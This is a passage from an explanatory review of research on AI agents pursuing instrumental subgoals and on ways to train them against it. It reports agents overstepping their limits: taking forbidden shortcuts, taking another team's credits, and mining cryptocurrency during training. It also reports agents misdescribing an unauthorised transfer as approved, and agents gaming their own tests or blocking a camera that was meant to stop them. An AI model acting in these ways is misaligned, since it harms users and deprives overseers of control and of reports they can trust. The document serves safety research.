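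The tasks never instruct the agent to take the shortcut. A program checks the state of the system afterwards, so the result depends mainly on what the agent did rather than how it explained itself. Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The published rates and differences imply the following counts.

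| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure available | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with the task described as critical | 4 |
| Critical, with existential stakes | 3 |
| Policy on the shortcut left vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

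Blocking the official procedure raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points, while raising the stakes had almost no effect. That makes sense if agents take shortcuts to finish the task. They completed 98.9% of tasks when the official procedure was available, usually by following it, so shortcuts could barely improve their completion rate. But a shortcut was often the only way to succeed once the procedure was blocked.

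In the two conditions that permitted the shortcut, agents took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. This comparison resembles Ward and colleagues' test for an agent's reasons, and it suggests that agents took the shortcut in large part because it was useful. But using a permitted shortcut breaks no rule, so these 18 of the 86 cases are not misconduct. In another 14, the policy was unclear.

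The cases were concentrated in a few models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 66.3% of them, taking the shortcut in about 17% of their runs. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of their runs, and two of those, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9% of cases: the cloud budget, the maintenance freeze, and a set of analyses due before a machine was shut down for good.

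All ten models faced the same incentives, so incentives alone can't explain the differences between them. When GLM-5.1 found the official procedure blocked in the budget task, it took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. How developers built or trained these models affects whether they take a useful shortcut. Thorstad says this step, from an action being useful to an agent pursuing it, needs a separate argument.

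Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also read the records of all 86 cases and confirmed that 83 were shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official procedure first. In 69, it had opened the policy or another document that set out the limits before it crossed them. Some agents then misdescribed what they had done, including one that called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". The records did not show coherent strategic planning against the users.

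Two simple measures reduced the problem in a follow-up with the two Gemini models and the three tasks with the most cases. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy lowered this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle.

The test is more realistic than asking a model for a written plan, but its tasks are short and no real people are affected. Only 11 records clearly show a model suspecting a test, although models may have suspected one in other records without writing it down. The results show that some models will break rules to gain resources or disable controls when this helps them finish their current task, but not that a model has a lasting goal of its own or would gather resources for later tasks.

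### Unrequested computing during ROME's training

*Let It Flow* describes an incident during training, whereas the behaviour in *Instrumental Choices* appeared in tests of finished models. Developers were training the agent ROME to write and run code over many turns when a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged suspicious traffic from their servers. They first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred across several training runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

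The records showed that the agent had started these actions itself. It had tried to reach parts of the internal network, opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, and used the graphics processors provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency. The developers report that no prompt contained instructions to do any of this and that the tasks did not require it. In response, they collected examples of unsafe situations and safe ways to handle them for use in later training.

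This confirms that an agent used computing resources for an unrequested purpose during reinforcement learning. The evidence consists of the agent's actions, which the firewall detected without any test designed to provoke them. They occurred during training on long tasks, where gaining access or computing power could in principle help an agent later in the same run.

It is much less clear whether the mining was an instrumental subgoal. The developers call these actions "instrumental side effects" but do not identify a goal the actions served. Mining took computing power away from training, and the report does not show that the agent could have spent the proceeds or that episodes with mining scored higher. The model may have copied a pattern from the code and text it had learned from, and training may have neither rewarded nor discouraged the mining. To find out, researchers could compare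 the scores of episodes with and without mining, and check whether the agent still mined when the proceeds could not help it.

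## Training agents to look less far ahead

If agents gather resources or resist shutdown because this brings more reward later, training them to maximize only immediate reward should remove that incentive. With a discount factor of γ = 0, for example, the agent that could disable its off switch by giving up one step's reward would keep working instead.

But a short-sighted agent also fails at ordinary tasks that need foresight, such as fetching the key to the chest. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a 2025 paper by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests a possible solution. The agent learns from one step at a time, and an overseer scores each step with the future in mind.

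### Three training objectives

The methods differ in what they train the agent to maximise when it takes action a in state s:

ordinary training: r(s, a) + expected discounted sum of all later rewards

one-step training: r(s, a)

MONA: r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, but it must score the action without seeing its eventual results.

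An overseer who knows that the chest in the corridor is locked could approve of each step towards the key. The agent would then fetch the key even though its training never counts the later reward for opening the chest. This resembles reward shaping, but training with shaped rewards usually still counts later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues exclude later rewards by cutting each run into one-step episodes, so the update for an action uses only that step's reward and approval.

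If the approval equals the best value obtainable from the next state, the agent's policy is provably optimal. If it equals the value an expert would get from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

Their Theorem 3.1 describes what each kind of agent can have an incentive to control. It uses the instrumental control incentives defined earlier, which depend on causal chains from the agent's action to its score. Under ordinary training, these chains run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, the score for an action is complete after one step, so the agent can have an incentive to control the state its action produces, the reward for that step and the approval, but no later state or reward.

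In the earlier break-in example, a MONA agent's score for the first step would not include the payments it could later give itself. The agent would gain by starting the break-in only if the overseer's approval made up for the reward it lost by not working.

The theorem concerns what training rewards, but a trained agent may do other things. A language model can have goals from earlier training, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not guarantee that the model will stop pursuing them. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good.

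### An agent that writes its own tests

The paper's main experiment represents a developer who cannot fully check an agent's work and relies on the agent for part of the evaluation. The agent, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, must solve short programming problems in two steps.

In the first step, the agent reads a problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. A fixed copy of the model rates the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but it is not instructed to check whether they cover the whole problem. In the second step, the agent writes a program. The reward for the program is the share of the agent's tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character of code. The test rating counts a tenth as much as this reward.

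Farquhar and colleagues trained agents on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at these problems to learn much otherwise. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also used the reward for the program to reinforce the tests that came before it.

Suppose, for example, that thorough tests get a rating of 0.9 and the program then passes seven of them, while trivial tests get 0.8 and the program passes all ten. Ignoring the penalty for length, the rewards are:

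| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training favours the higher total, so it reinforces trivial tests. MONA scores the first step by the rating alone and reinforces thorough ones.

The agents learned what this comparison predicts. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds wrote better programs than before, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. By about 500 steps, it was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to write a program that sorts a list, it used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in all ten tests, and its program returned the list unchanged. A program that sorted the list would also have passed, but its eight extra characters would have lowered the agent's reward by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agent's programs returned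 a constant. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function.

Across the evaluation problems, ordinary training produced higher measured reward than MONA but lower scores on separate, high-quality tests that the agents had not written. For example, the ordinary agent's sorting program passed all ten tests that the agent had written, but it would fail on any list that was not already in order.

This experiment is good evidence for the main argument because the two methods used the same model, problems and reward for each step. Both agents tried trivial tests during training, but only the ordinary agent learned to rely on them. The trivial tests were a means to a later reward, and they disappeared when that reward no longer counted towards the first step. The experiment does not test whether the same happens with acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown.

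In an interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, why the MONA agent did not write trivial tests, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner said that the model rating the tests probably gave fuller tests higher ratings despite its instructions, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. If trivial and fuller tests had been rated equally, MONA would have given the agent no incentive to choose either kind, and its choice would have depended on how it tended to write tests before training.

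### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues also used a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. When the researchers kept the approval the same but made the agent count rewards further ahead, it became more likely to block the camera.

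*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates of cheating and intended behavior from data the original team released. A neural network with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it cheated in 0% and did the task as intended in 99.9%. However, the approval in this test came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, and real overseers will rarely have one.

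Heath therefore replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, the other whether it would lead to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The best agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of Heath's settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

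### Cheating in one step and losing good strategies

MONA does not prevent cheating that earns reward within a single step. In the test-writing experiment, agents sometimes wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned a stored answer. The penalty for long programs discouraged this. A chatbot that flatters its users is another example, since it can earn approval with one response.

How much MONA differs from ordinary training depends on what the designer counts as a step. If the whole 20-turn task from the previous section were one step, the command that kept the session open would lead to reward within that step, and MONA would reinforce it just as ordinary training does. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate them accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm in a single step. They acknowledge that this could severely constrain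 a very capable agent.

The agent also fails to learn good strategies that the overseer does not appreciate. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, top players at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would have been difficult, if not impossible, for a program trained with MONA to learn.

Filan is less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Filan proposed training a Go program with a good amateur's judgement as the approval and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner expects that MONA could go well beyond human ability, because he can often recognise a great research proposal that he would not have thought of himself. The Go experiment would test this directly, but it was only a proposal at the time.

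Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They intended it for later systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate.

### When approval depends on outcomes

Approval can bring later rewards back into training if it depends on what happens after the action. In the extreme case, the overseer waits until the task is over and approves of each action according to the rewards that followed, which amounts to ordinary training. A less obvious mistake is to have a second, fixed model finish the task and base the approval on the result. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this in another environment, the agent learned to steer the second model into completing the hack.

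An overseer who only predicts outcomes can make a similar mistake. Filan describes an objection from Richard Ngo, who imagined an AI system writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, predicts that the finished book will sell well, and approves. But the overseer does not foresee that the book will turn into propaganda for AI, so the approval rewards the first step of a plan the overseer would reject.

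Filan points out that more foresight can make an overseer less safe. The danger arises when the overseer predicts that the agent will get a high score but does not understand how. An overseer who does not foresee the score has no reason to give extra approval, and one who foresees both the score and the method will disapprove. Lindner thinks a person imagining the consequences is unlikely to predict the score without the method, but he accepts that this could happen with a prediction market, where some traders might spot the hack and bet that it will work. Filan's harder case is an agent that sets up a company to make a profit, where the overseer can predict that the company will make money but not how.

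The same reasoning applies to instrumental subgoals. An overseer who thinks that money or computing power would help with a task may approve of acquiring them, and a MONA agent will then learn to do so. The agent has no incentive to gather resources for reasons that the overseer does not see, but it may still gather too much if the overseer misjudges how much is enough.

### Short-sighted learners that act for the future

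A training procedure can also reward foresight that the objective does not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this five years before MONA, using learners that can change their own future inputs. For example, a news service might score its recommender on how well it predicts readers' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. If it learns only from its current prediction, training should give it no incentive to drive readers away.

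Their simplest test for reinforcement learning is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent should therefore cooperate if γ is above 1/2 and defect if γ is 0.

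Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, and agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. When the procedure compares agents, one that always cooperates is earning 0 and one that always defects is earning −0.5. The procedure therefore copies the cooperators, even though each agent's own updates push it towards defecting.

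Q-learning sometimes failed the test without any such selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. It could not see its previous choice, and it tended to repeat itself. Its estimate for cooperating therefore came largely from cooperating after it had just cooperated, which earned 0, and its estimate for defecting came largely from defecting after it had just defected, which earned −0.5. This hid the immediate advantage of defecting and left the two estimates nearly equal. With access to its previous choice, the agent could have learned separate values for each row of the table, and defecting is better in both rows.

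In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in the readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent such effects by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from its actions would go to another learner. This largely worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news service.

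These results matter for MONA because Theorem 3.1 covers the objective for each action, not how developers choose among trained agents. A developer who trained several MONA agents and kept the one that completed the most tasks would be selecting for long-run results, much as population-based training does. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a short-sighted agent can begin a longer hack by accident if the first step earns a high reward. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks.

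### Penalising changes in what an agent could achieve

Another approach lets the agent keep its foresight but penalises it for changing what it could achieve. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, test a method of this kind called *attainable utility preservation*. The designer chooses n auxiliary goals, which can be random, and replaces the agent's reward R(s, a) with:

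R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summing over the auxiliary goals i

Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get on goal i after taking action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an action earns 1 on the main task, lowers the best return on one auxiliary goal from 10 to 4, and raises it on another from 2 to 6. The changes are 6 and 4, which average 5, so with λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.5 and the agent still gains 0.5. With λ at 0.3, the penalty is 1.5 and doing nothing is better.

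The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it discourages the agent from both gaining power and breaking things. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the right one once its designers correct any mistake in its reward.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which agents build and remove patterns of living cells. The main reward ignored green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them. In a task where new cells appeared at random, an agent with one auxiliary goal earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent without the penalty. The auxiliary goal came from a network that had learned to compress views of the game into a single number, and it was not specific to green cells.

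The main objection is that the penalty measures only what the agent could achieve. Turner and colleagues note that an agent may have distant effects that do not change its auxiliary values. It could harm people without penalty if the harm did not change what it could achieve.

The penalty can also be too small when the agent could gain the same power later. Suppose the agent that can disable its off switch has one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent keeps running. At γ = 0.9, the agent can get a return of 9.1 on that goal if it disables the switch now, or 8.4 if it does nothing for one step and then disables the switch. The penalty is therefore only about 0.7λ, while disabling the switch raises the main return by 2.8, from 5.3 to 8.1. To deter the agent, λ would have to be almost 4.

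A large penalty can also make an agent useless. In SafeLife, agents became more cautious when the penalty weight λ rose to 0.5, and at higher settings they stopped moving. Turner acknowledges in his 2022 thesis, which includes this work, that he does not offer a method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.
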